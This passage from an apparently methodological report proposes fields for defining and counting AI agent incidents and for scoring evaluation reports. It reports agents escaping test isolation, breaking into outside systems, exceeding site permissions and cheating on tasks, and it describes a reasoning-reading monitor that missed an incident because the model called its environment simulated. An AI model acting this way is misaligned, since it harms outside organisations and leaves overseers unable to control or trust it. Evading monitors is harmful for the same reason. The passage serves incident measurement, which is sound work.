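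STREAM requires less. McCaslin and colleagues give minimum credit to a source that reports an uncertainty measure, including the confidence level if the measure is a confidence interval, and full credit if it also reports the number of runs. They don't require an explanation of what the interval covers. One of their model answers reports a mean of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the same mean. If that is the spread between the ten runs, it implies an interval of plus or minus 5.1 points, close to the published 5.2. The published interval therefore probably leaves out uncertainty from the choice of questions, and a reader who wants to know how the model would do on similar questions would need a wider one.

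## Fields for incident definitions

Reports on AI agents often include a count of incidents as well as scores. "We recorded three incidents" looks simpler than "the model scored 83%", but readers can't interpret it without five facts:

- the qualifying event, meaning what the model had to do for the testers to count it
- the severity threshold, below which they left events out
- the denominator, such as the number of runs, sessions, users or hours
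- how the testers detected events, and who did the detecting
- the period and the systems that the count covers.

### One test and three rates

Suppose testers run an agent, Heron 2, on office work 1,000 times. In 40 runs the agent attempts an unauthorised action, such as opening a folder its instructions forbid it to open. It completes the action in 12 of those runs, and in 3 of the 12 the action affects something outside the test environment.

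| What counts as an incident | Runs | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempt at an unauthorised action | 40 | 4% |
| A completed unauthorised action | 12 | 1.2% |
| An effect outside the test environment | 3 | 0.3% |

All three rates are correct, and the highest is 13 times the lowest. If one developer counts attempts and another counts outside effects, the model with the lower rate may well behave worse.

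The denominator can change the rate just as much. If only 400 of the runs included an off-limits folder, the 40 runs in which the agent attempted an unauthorised action are 10% of the runs where it could have done so. If all runs lasted two hours on average, the same 40 runs give a rate of 20 per 1,000 hours of work.

Testers also have to decide whether to count actions, runs or connected series of events. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The AI Incident Database, a public register, covers all 19 as a single incident in *Incident 1633*.

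### What a detector misses

The rates above assume that the testers found every event. If their detector misses half of them, 40 detected attempts imply about 80 real ones, and the true rate is about 8%, not 4%. False alarms raise the measured rate. A detector that catches 20 of 40 real events and wrongly flags 1% of the other 960 runs will flag about 30 runs, about a third of them wrongly, so somebody has to review the flagged runs.

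Testers can estimate how many events a detector misses by planting known events in the logs and checking how many it finds. The estimate will be rough if they plant only a few. A detector that finds 10 of 20 planted events could plausibly have a true detection rate from 30% to 70%. If it detects 40 attempts, the real number could be from roughly 60 to 130.

Doubling the count is reasonable only if the detector misses all kinds of event equally often, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it may not. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught them. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to treat the model's actions as harmless.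 This kind of monitor is weakest when a model's reasoning justifies a harmful action.

A team that searches harder for incidents will report more of them, so a checklist should give credit for describing the search, whatever it found. A source that states that nobody measured how many events the detector misses should earn the point.

### When the count is zero

"No incidents in 300 runs" doesn't mean that the rate is zero. The textbook interval for a score breaks down at zero, so testers need another calculation. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no events in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

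(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%

If the true incident rate were 0.5%, a test of 300 runs would still have no incidents 22% of the time, so a clean record can't rule that rate out. At a rate of 2%, this would happen in only about one test in 400. For larger tests with no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the rate is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

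The bound applies to detected events. If the detector misses half of them, zero detections in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. BTW Media, a technology news site, makes the same point about Anthropic's disclosures, saying that a report of zero incidents means little unless readers know that the controls would have detected one.

The assumption that the runs are independent is also weak. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the testers have only 30 independent observations and the bound rises to 9.5%.

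Agents can also influence one another. In AISI's test, 9 of the 10 affected runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no incidents in a total of 44 runs, which would give an upper bound of 6.6% on their incident rate if the runs were independent and the models alike. But some agents left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them, so the chance of an incident in one run depended partly on earlier runs.

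### What official definitions count

A drafter could borrow a definition from a government or an international body. Most of these definitions require that harm occurred, so they exclude near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) distinguishes incidents from hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The listed harms are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

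The EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" lists similar harms but sets a higher threshold. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. For example, developers have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

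California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of "critical safety incident":

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.

All three kinds of incident require harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also includes a fourth kind that doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

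New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version aligns some key definitions with California's. The act gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| Definition | Does a near miss count? | Does an event inside a test count? |
|---|---|---|
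| OECD incident | No | Yes, if it led to a listed harm |
| OECD hazard | Yes | Yes, if it could plausibly have led to one |
| EU AI Act | No | Disputed, because the Act exempts research |
| EU code of practice | No | Probably, if a listed harm followed |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer | Yes, if it caused a listed harm; provoked deception is excluded |
| New York's RAISE Act | Appears to follow California | Appears to follow California |

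In the Heron 2 example, all 40 attempts might be OECD hazards, and at most 3 would be OECD incidents. Probably none would meet California's definition of a critical safety incident unless somebody was hurt.

Legislators wrote these definitions to decide when a company must notify the authorities, and the definitions suit that purpose better than they suit a checklist. According to the statutory texts that Counsel Stack and IRMI reproduce, both states require the same four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Nobody could calculate a rate from such reports, because they have no denominator.

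### The 2026 disclosures

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. AISI also reported a case of its own. Which of the three cases count as incidents depends on the definition used, even though they look alike in a headline.

OpenAI's agents defeated the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes no breakout, because a misconfiguration had left internet access open in the tests, although the models had been told there was none. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access.

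| Definition | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model broke through a barrier around the test | Yes | No | No |
| The model took unauthorised action against outsiders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders suffered harm | Yes | Yes | None identified |

A field that covers only "escapes" would therefore record nothing for Anthropic or AISI, even though Anthropic's models obtained real credentials and customer data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt notice when a model circumvents security controls. Such a rule would cover near misses and tests but might not cover Anthropic's incidents, because the path to the internet was open.

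The companies' counts also show why the other fields matter. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents in six runs, or 0.004% of those reviewed. In August it found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no further cases "of similar or worse severity".

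Seven affected runs out of 481 million is a rate about 3,000 times lower than the first, but the models had not become any safer. The larger set included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as training sessions and logs of subordinate agents. BTW Media argues that even the 141,006 figure describes the scope of a review and can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, configuration and opportunity. A better denominator would be the number of runs that had both an instruction to hack and an open connection.

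Both companies set the severity threshold by comparison with specific incidents. Anthropic found nothing else as severe as the four incidents, and OpenAI stated in July that it had found no other activity at the severity or scale of the Hugging Face break-in. In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, plus "a few accounts" in other evaluations. A reader who saw only the severity statement would not have known about those accounts. An incident definition should therefore include what falls below the threshold, for example "we did not count access to single accounts".

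The dates also differ between sources. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the timeline runs from May 12 to July 19, when a security alert led to the investigation. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp its significance. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers June 26 to July 13. The figure of about 1,200 agents in Greenblatt's summary of that investigation (2026) covers July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope, so dividing it by ten weeks of testing would give a meaningless rate.

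Because incidents may be detected late, a source should also state when the testers stopped looking. In June, Anthropic could truthfully have reported that it knew of no such incidents, although at least one had happened five months earlier. The first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything either, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no incident occurred.

### Why tests need a definition of their own

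European regulators have had to decide which rules apply to these events. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies briefed them before going public. The Commission sent formal requests for information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU and plans to open proceedings as early as December. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

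Another case shows that "unauthorised access" is too narrow a definition, because it excludes agents that are allowed to access a site but exceed their permissions there. In May, OpenAI agents allegedly posted about 18,000 messages on a German website for programmers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, the agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it.

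A definition based on harmful acts also fails, because breaking into a computer is the assignment in a hacking test. The same act can be a success against the intended target and an incident against anyone else, so the definition has to start from what the testers authorised. AISI already defines cheating in its cybersecurity tests this way, as going outside a task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. The voluntary practices from three US agencies also start from the operator's rules.

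This works only if someone has written down the scope. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the real company and the fictional target had the same name. Anthropic calls the attack reckless, but an outside coder with no list of permitted targets would struggle to classify the model's first steps.

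A checklist could define an incident in a test as any action by the model towards a system, account or person that the testers had not authorised for that run, whether or not it succeeded or caused harm. Sources can then give separate numbers for attempts, completed actions and outside effects, as in the Heron 2 example. Behaviour that a test was built to provoke should be reported as a result, not an incident. For example, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, and the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Adding these to an incident count would penalise the company for investigating.

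### Three published rates

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's cheating rates for five models, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The table shows the GPT-5.4 rate beside the rates from AISI's July test and Anthropic's first review.

| | Cheating by GPT-5.4 (AISI) | Unauthorised actions online (AISI) | Access to outside systems (Anthropic) |
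|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) | 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) | 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004%) |
| Qualifying event | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Severity threshold | None: any breach of scope or rules | None: any action beyond the scope | None: any unauthorised access |
| Denominator | Supplied | Supplied, with separate totals for two models | Supplied, but very mixed |
| Detection | Supplied, with a caveat about undetected cases | Supplied: a security alert, then software scans and expert review | Supplied: a search of transcripts, which missed a fourth incident |
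| Period and systems | Models and type of test | July 25–28, seven models | Dates of the incidents, but not of all the runs |

Google's reported safety change for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a rise of 1.17 percentage points, is less well reported because the card includes the detection field but no denominator.

The three rates in the table are unsuitable for ranking models because each uses a different qualifying event. Even figures for the same model can differ widely. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts in Anthropic's simulation, acted beyond its scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) at AISI, and accounted for one of the affected runs in Anthropic's review. None of these figures measures how often customers would see such incidents, since the real tests ran without the released product's safeguards. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in such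 tests can fall more than a hundredfold with the ordinary ChatGPT software and system prompt.

### The fields to require

The five fields should apply to every test of an agent, including those whose reports never mention incidents. If they applied only to sources that report a count, a team could avoid losing points by omitting the count. A team that didn't search for incidents can say so, which earns the detection point and makes the other four fields inapplicable.

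| Field | Minimum requirement | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying event | State what the model was authorised to do, what counted as a breach and whether attempts count | "We counted every run in which the agent tried to use anything outside its written list of folders." | "We looked for unsafe behaviour." |
| Severity threshold | Give the lowest level counted and the number at each level | "We had no threshold: 40 runs had an attempt, 12 of them a completed action, and 3 of those an outside effect." | "There were no serious incidents." |
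| Denominator | Give the number and unit, and how many offered an opportunity | "There were 1,000 runs, and 400 included a forbidden folder." | "Incidents were extremely rare." |
| Detection | State who or what searched, how much they covered and what share of known events they find, or that nobody measured it | "Software scanned every log and an engineer read each flagged one; the software found 10 of 20 planted events." | "We monitored all tests closely." |
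| Period and systems | Give the dates of the runs, the end of the search, the model version and the safeguards | "We ran heron-2-0914 without output filters on October 5–16, and searched the logs until November 20." | "We found no incidents during testing." |

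## Writing the scoring sheet and coding published evaluations

Coders use a scoring sheet to turn what a source reports into numbers. For every field, the sheet needs a question, a few possible scores, an example sentence for each score and a space for evidence. Without these, two careful coders can score the same sentence differently.

### From a field to a scoring rule

For each STREAM criterion, McCaslin and colleagues divide the required facts into a minimum and a set of additions. A source scores 0.5 points if it reports the complete minimum, 1 if it also reports all or most of the additions, and 0 otherwise.

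In the criterion on uncertainty and runs, the uncertainty measure is the minimum and the number of runs is an addition. The other addition is a clear numerical label, so an error bar without figures is not enough for full credit. Three invented sentences about Heron 2 would score as follows:

| Sentence | Minimum | Additions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heron 2 scored 83% in one complete run (95% confidence interval 74% to 89%)." | Complete | Complete | 1 |
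| "Heron 2 scored 83% (95% confidence interval 74% to 89%)." | Complete | No run count | 0.5 |
| "Heron 2 scored 83%, the average of ten complete runs." | No uncertainty measure | Run count only | 0 |

The last sentence scores zero, even though it gives the run count readers need, because STREAM gives no credit for additions when the minimum is incomplete. Separate fields for the interval and the number of runs avoid this problem and show readers which of the two is missing.

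The scoring sheet should also replace "all or most" with a number for each criterion. The uncertainty criterion has two additions, so "most" must mean both, but the elicitation criterion has seven, and one coder might accept four while another insists on six.

Example sentences, or anchors, are most useful for borderline cases. Take "83% ± 4". A coder who reads the 4 as a standard error would give 0.5 under STREAM. A coder who reads it as a confidence interval would give 0, because an interval needs its confidence level. An anchor settles the matter in advance, as in this entry for a separate interval field:

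| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the source give a range for the score, with its level and method? |
| Score 1 | All three: "The 95% Wilson interval is 74% to 89%." |
| Score 0.5 | A range or a ± figure without the level or the method: "83% ± 4." |
| Score 0 | No figures: "The margin of error was small." |
| Evidence to record | The exact words, their location, the document version and a one-sentence reason; for a 0, the places the coder searched |

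No quotation can prove that a fact is missing, so the list of places searched is the only evidence that another person can check.

### Fields that do not apply and other awkward cases

A field does not apply if the thing it describes did not exist, such as a harness in a test without tools. Coders need a separate code for this, which they should use only if the source or the nature of the test shows that the thing was absent. Otherwise, a field that the source does not report scores 0.

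STREAM has two kinds of conditional requirement. Some begin "only if", and coders can usually check the condition, for example whether the testers used a subset of a longer test. Others begin "where applicable", such as the requirement to note any problems during a human baseline test, but a coder can't know whether there were any. McCaslin and colleagues accept that failures to comply will often be invisible and may not affect the score. A scoring sheet can avoid this by asking for a statement either way: "Describe any problems, or state that there were none."

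The choice of denominator can change a report's score and its rank. Suppose a checklist has 16 general fields and 4 that apply only to agent tests. A report on a question-and-answer test earns 12 points, and a report on an agent test earns 14. If every report is marked out of 20, the scores are 60% and 70%. If only applicable fields count, the question-and-answer report scores 12 out of 16, or 75%, while the agent report stays at 70%.

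The completeness score should count only applicable fields, and the number of applicable fields should appear beside it. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, had language models score clinical trial reports on the 37 CONSORT items, but gave inapplicable items 0 and kept the denominator at 37. They set 90% as the benchmark for high-quality reporting. In a separate set of 150 trials, He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, found that about 15% of item judgments were "not applicable". With that share of inapplicable items, a flawless report could score at most about 85% under the fixed denominator, which is below the benchmark.

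However, counting only applicable fields can raise a source's score when it leaves information out. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable STREAM criteria for ProtocolQA, a laboratory test that OpenAI had converted to short answers. Under STREAM's conditions, the total can be 20 only if there is a human baseline and none of the grader criteria apply. But short answers normally need a grader, and OpenAI didn't identify one. If the three criteria for human graders or the three for model graders had applied and scored 0, the share would have fallen from 55% to 48%. Coders can prevent this by scoring the grader fields 0 whenever a test needs a grader and the source doesn't identify one.

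The scoring sheet should list the pages coders may consult and say when a statement in one place counts for an evaluation reported elsewhere. A general statement, such as "all tests used high effort", should count for every evaluation it clearly covers, except any whose own entry contradicts it. A link to an earlier model's card should get no credit unless the source being scored confirms that the information still holds for the new model.

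Attested omissions also need their own code. If a source reports 12 of 16 applicable fields in full, gives acceptable attestations for two and omits the other two, it scores 88% if the attestations count and 75% if they don't.

Contradictions are common even in careful documents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) presents a system for scoring the documentation of AI models. Its text gives the number of subsections in the framework as 23, but its table lists 36. The coder should record both statements. A reasonable rule is to give 0.5 if readers can settle the contradiction from the source itself, as they can here by counting the rows, and 0 if they can't. A dated correction that identifies the right figure should restore full marks.

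### Equal weights and chosen weights

Weights determine how much each field contributes to the total. Mamirov and colleagues' framework covers a model's whole documentation, including its training data and energy use. They assign 25% of the score to safety evaluation and 20% to critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. They argue that these weights expose gaps that unweighted scores hide. The table compares their weights with those each section would have if all 36 subsections counted equally.

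| Section | Subsections | Atlas weight | Weight if all subsections are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 9 | 15% | 25% |
| Inputs and outputs | 3 | 6% | 8% |
| Model data | 3 | 15% | 8% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 3 | 5% | 8% |
| Intended use | 3 | 10% | 8% |
| Critical risk | 5 | 20% | 14% |
| Safety evaluation | 9 | 25% | 25% |
| Risk mitigations | 1 | 4% | 3% |

Safety evaluation gets 25% of the score under the chosen weights, and it would get the same if every subsection counted equally, because it has a quarter of the subsections. The chosen weights mainly shift points from model details to critical risk and model data.

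That shift can reverse a ranking. With equal weights, a source missing only the critical-risk section would score 86%, and one missing only the model details would score 75%. With the Atlas weights, they would score 80% and 85%.

Equal weights also favor some topics over others, because a drafter gives a topic more weight by splitting it into more fields. Seven fields on runs and uncertainty would together count seven times as much as one on the model version. Equal weights are still a sensible default, since readers understand them at once and the drafter has fewer numbers to defend. A drafter who prefers other weights should tie them to the decision that the checklist serves, fix them before coding starts and publish the equal-weight scores as well. If the ranking of the sources changes with the weights, it should be published only with a warning that it does. Mamirov and colleagues also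 acknowledge that developers could concentrate on the heavily weighted sections and neglect the rest.

### The coding procedure

A team testing whether a checklist separates well-reported from poorly reported sources needs to start coding with a sample that contains both. Reed and colleagues had a different aim, which was to find good practice, so they could choose three model reports that were among the most detailed of spring 2025. They left out some companies that had published no report for their flagship model or too little to compare with STREAM.

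The team can sample evaluations by listing model reports, third-party reports, benchmark papers and leaderboard entries separately and drawing at random from each list. It can add sources that informed readers consider especially clear or unclear, as long as those readers made that judgment without using the checklist. Evaluations from one document tend to share strengths and faults, so two or three from each of 20 documents are more informative than 50 from a single system card.

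Next, the team saves a dated copy of every source and every linked methods page. It should also use the same edition of the checklist for every source. Tsybulnik and colleagues included only trials published before CONSORT's April 2025 revision, so that one edition applied to all of them.

The team then runs a pilot to find unclear rules. Everyone codes the same few sources, which should come from outside the main sample. The team compares scores, rewrites the rules that caused disagreement and tries again. If a rule changes after the main coding begins, the team must recode that field in every source.

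Two coders then score each source without seeing each other's work. In the study by Reed and colleagues, each analyst recorded the relevant text, table or figure for every element of a criterion and decided whether the source met that element, and only then scored the criterion and wrote a brief reason. Only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report, because of a lack of time. These analysts had helped to draft their checklist. At least one coder should be someone who did not, because an outsider can rely only on the checklist's wording.

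Written reasons make the next step, adjudication, much quicker. Coders can agree quickly when one found a sentence in an appendix that the other missed. If both read the same sentence differently, the rule may be unclear. Reed and colleagues discussed disagreements in a group of three and took a majority vote on the few that remained. In the study by He and colleagues, a senior methodologist decided. Either method works, but the team should calculate agreement from the original scores and keep them on file, because the scores after discussion don't show how clear the rules were.

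Finally, the developer or other publisher can reply. Reed and colleagues sent each company a summary of the judgments on its report and the reasons for them, invited objections, and considered these before settling the scores. A reply should change a score only if it points to something in the saved source that the coders missed or misread. New information from the company, even if true and useful, should not change the score, because readers of the source did not have it. Publishers also have little reason to point out scores that are too high, so replies will tend to push scores up. To offset this, the coders can recheck a random sample of the passes at the same stage.

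### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of judgments on which two coders agree. It can be misleading, because coders who rarely find a fact will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Suppose two coders check 100 sources for a rarely reported fact, such as the share of planted incidents that a detector found.

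| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 2 | 4 |
| Coder A: absent | 4 | 90 |

The two coders agree on 92 of the 100 sources. Each marks the fact as present in 6 sources and absent in 94, so chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94², or about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

Both figures are correct. The coders almost always agreed that the fact was absent, but of the ten sources in which at least one coder found it, both found it in only two. If the fact had been common, with 46 joint judgments of "present" and 46 of "absent", the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

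A drafter who deletes every field with a low kappa will therefore tend to delete rarely reported fields, which may be the ones that distinguish the best sources. Kappa is also unstable when one answer is rare. If the coders had agreed on "present" in two of the eight disputed cases, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. A better approach is to publish the four counts, discuss the disputed cases and add sources likely to contain the fact.

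*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors in Evaluating STROBE* (2026) uses Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Switching to AC1 raises the coefficient for the table above to 0.91 without making the coders any more reliable, so comparing one study's AC1 with another's kappa would be misleading.

For scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 0.5 the same as one between 0 and 1. Weighted kappa penalises the smaller gap less and suits two coders who both score everything. "Not applicable" isn't a point on that scale, so the team can first measure agreement on whether a field applies, then compare scores where both coders thought it did.

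Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can weight disagreements by size. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends it when scores are missing or the number of coders varies between items, and when three or more coders use an ordered scale. It would suit a project like Reed and colleagues', in which one report had a single initial coder. Alpha still has the rare-field problem, though, and is also about 0.29 for the table above.

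### How much agreement is enough

Many researchers use the Landis and Koch scale, which labels a kappa above 0.41 "moderate" and one above 0.61 "substantial". Caban objects that the scale came from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI evaluation. Krippendorff considers an alpha of 0.80 enough for reliable conclusions and 0.667 the minimum for tentative ones. Caban proposes thresholds of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or compliance.

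These cut-offs are conventions. None was calculated from the harm a given level of disagreement would do, and Caban presents the 0.70 and 0.80 levels as proposals. They can also be hard to meet. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite a study in which two trained reviewers agreed completely on explicit CONSORT items, such as the inclusion criteria, but had kappas of only 0.53 and 0.54 on two items that required judgment.

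A more useful test is to calculate each source's total separately for each coder. If both sets of totals put the sources in nearly the same order, the remaining disagreement matters little for a ranking. If a source is near the top for one coder and in the middle for the other, an overall kappa of 0.75 isn't enough reason to trust the ranking. If agreement on a field stays low after the team rewrites the rules, the team can report a range of scores. Caban did this in a survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation. Agreement on whether papers had misused reliability statistics was below Caban's minimum of 0.67, so Caban reported the misuse rate as 80%, with a range from 60.7% to 84.4%.

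### Coding by language model

Language models make coding cheap. For each subsection of the Atlas framework, Mamirov and colleagues' software searches the web for a model's documentation. Three language models then judge whether the documentation covers the subsection in detail, only mentions it or omits it, and the software uses the majority judgment. Scoring 50 AI models cost less than $3 in total.

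Mamirov and colleagues don't compare the labels with human coders' judgments, so the accuracy of the scores is unknown. As with repeated grading passes, a majority vote doesn't remove a leniency that all three models share. An "absent" label is also ambiguous, because the developer may never have published the fact or the web search may have missed it. The score measures how much information the software can find, which may differ from how well any one document informs its readers.

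The closest evidence on accuracy comes from medical checklists. He and colleagues compared 16 language models' ratings of 150 trials on 37 CONSORT items with the consensus of trained methodologists. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best, was right on about 81% of items, but its kappa was only 0.28. A coder who marked every item as adequately reported would have been right about 70% of the time.

The models were much worse at finding omissions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, the best result for inadequately reported items was 0.385. This may be partly because the prompt had the models list only the inadequate and inapplicable items, so anything a model overlooked counted as a pass. The models also often marked unreported items as "not applicable". For example, if an article didn't mention changes to the trial's methods, they reasoned that there had been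 none.

Other comparisons with people point the same way:

- *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool* covers a tool for judging medical guidelines. The language model's scores were 12.5 percentage points higher than people's on average, with almost no gap for clarity of presentation and a gap of 22.3 points for the involvement of stakeholders.
- *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of such studies, describes models that gave credit for missing details. On a reporting checklist for guidelines, language models scored about 25% higher than people.
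- In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, a model's kappa with human reviewers ranged from −0.07 to 0.43 across 26 items. Reducing the four-point ratings to yes or no raised agreement, with a kappa of up to 0.76.
- The STROBE study found complete agreement between models and human reviewers on standard formatting items and less on complex ones. It covered only 17 articles out of 189 screened, because *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors in evaluating STROBE* required a complete checklist from the authors. Those articles may have been unusually well reported.

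Caban's survey shows the same divide in papers about AI. Caban and three language models coded all 55 papers. Alpha was 0.83 for identifying the agreement statistic a paper reported, which is stated in the text, and between 0.37 and 0.54 for questions that required interpretation. Each model was very consistent when it identified the statistic again, so repeating a run is a poor way to detect a model's errors.

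Changing the model can also change the scores. Tsybulnik and colleagues had three models score the same 20 trials with the same prompt, on a scale of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average was 80.8% with ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody scored the trials by hand, so we don't know which model was most accurate. A team that switched models halfway through a project could mistake the effect of the switch, up to 26 points in this comparison, for a difference in reporting quality.

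Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies and may do better. A team that wants to use one should test it on sources that two people have already coded, and look at each field separately. The following errors deserve an audit:

| Error | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Credit for a missing fact | Delete the relevant sentence from some sources and see whether the score falls |
| "Not applicable" in place of "not reported" | Have a person review every "not applicable" |
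| An invented quotation | Search the saved source for the exact words |
| A related fact in place of the required one | Have a person read a random sample of passes with their quotations |
| A fact from the wrong evaluation or model | Compare the location of each quotation with the entry being scored |
| An overlooked table, figure or appendix | Have a person search again for a sample of the facts marked absent |
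| Leniency or severity throughout | Compare average scores with human coders' scores, field by field |

The quotation check is easy to automate and worth doing. Caban found that 8–10% of the models' supporting quotations did not appear in the papers, although the health economics study found no invented information.

He and colleagues suggest that a model could pass the obviously well-reported items, leaving people to check the rest. That would save time, but the model's mistakes are concentrated among the items it passes. Judging by their figures, roughly an eighth to a fifth of the items that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed were not adequately reported.

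It is safer to have the model answer a yes-or-no question about each element of each field, with a quotation for each yes. The team should then calculate the score from those answers by a fixed rule. People can check the quotations and code the fields that need judgment. The team should use one model version and one prompt for all sources, and should not rely only on a developer's own model to score that developer's report.

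## What earlier scoring exercises found

Researchers have been scoring published AI documentation against lists of fields since at least 2023. Their results give someone drafting a checklist some idea of which facts sources omit, but the scores depend heavily on which sources the researchers chose and where they looked for the information.

In October 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index team scored ten developers on 100 questions about their data, models and business practices, and the average was 37 out of 100 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). For BetterBench, in 2024, Anka Reuel, Amelia Hardy and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 recommended practices and found that most didn't report the statistical significance of their results or make the results easy to repeat. BetterBench covers how people design and maintain a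 benchmark as well as how they document it, so its scores mix evaluation quality with reporting quality.

Four later exercises give more information about how sources report evaluations. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports. Reuel and colleagues used Evaluation Cards to survey a public database of results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by a partly different team, rated how much detail sources give about subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. The fourth is the 2025 edition of the transparency index.

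| Exercise | Sample | Unit | Scale | Coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (Reed and colleagues) | 3 model reports, spring 2025 | One test in one report | Not met, partly met, met | Usually two researchers, then a group of three |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | 101,955 results in a database, June 2026 | One result, or one benchmark | Field filled or empty | Software |
| Social impacts (Reuel and colleagues) | 186 reports released with models, 248 later sources | One subject in one source, for one model | 0 to 3 for detail | 16 volunteers |
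| Transparency index (Wan and colleagues) | 13 developers, 2025 | One company and its main model | Yes or no on 100 indicators | The index team |

### Variation within one model report

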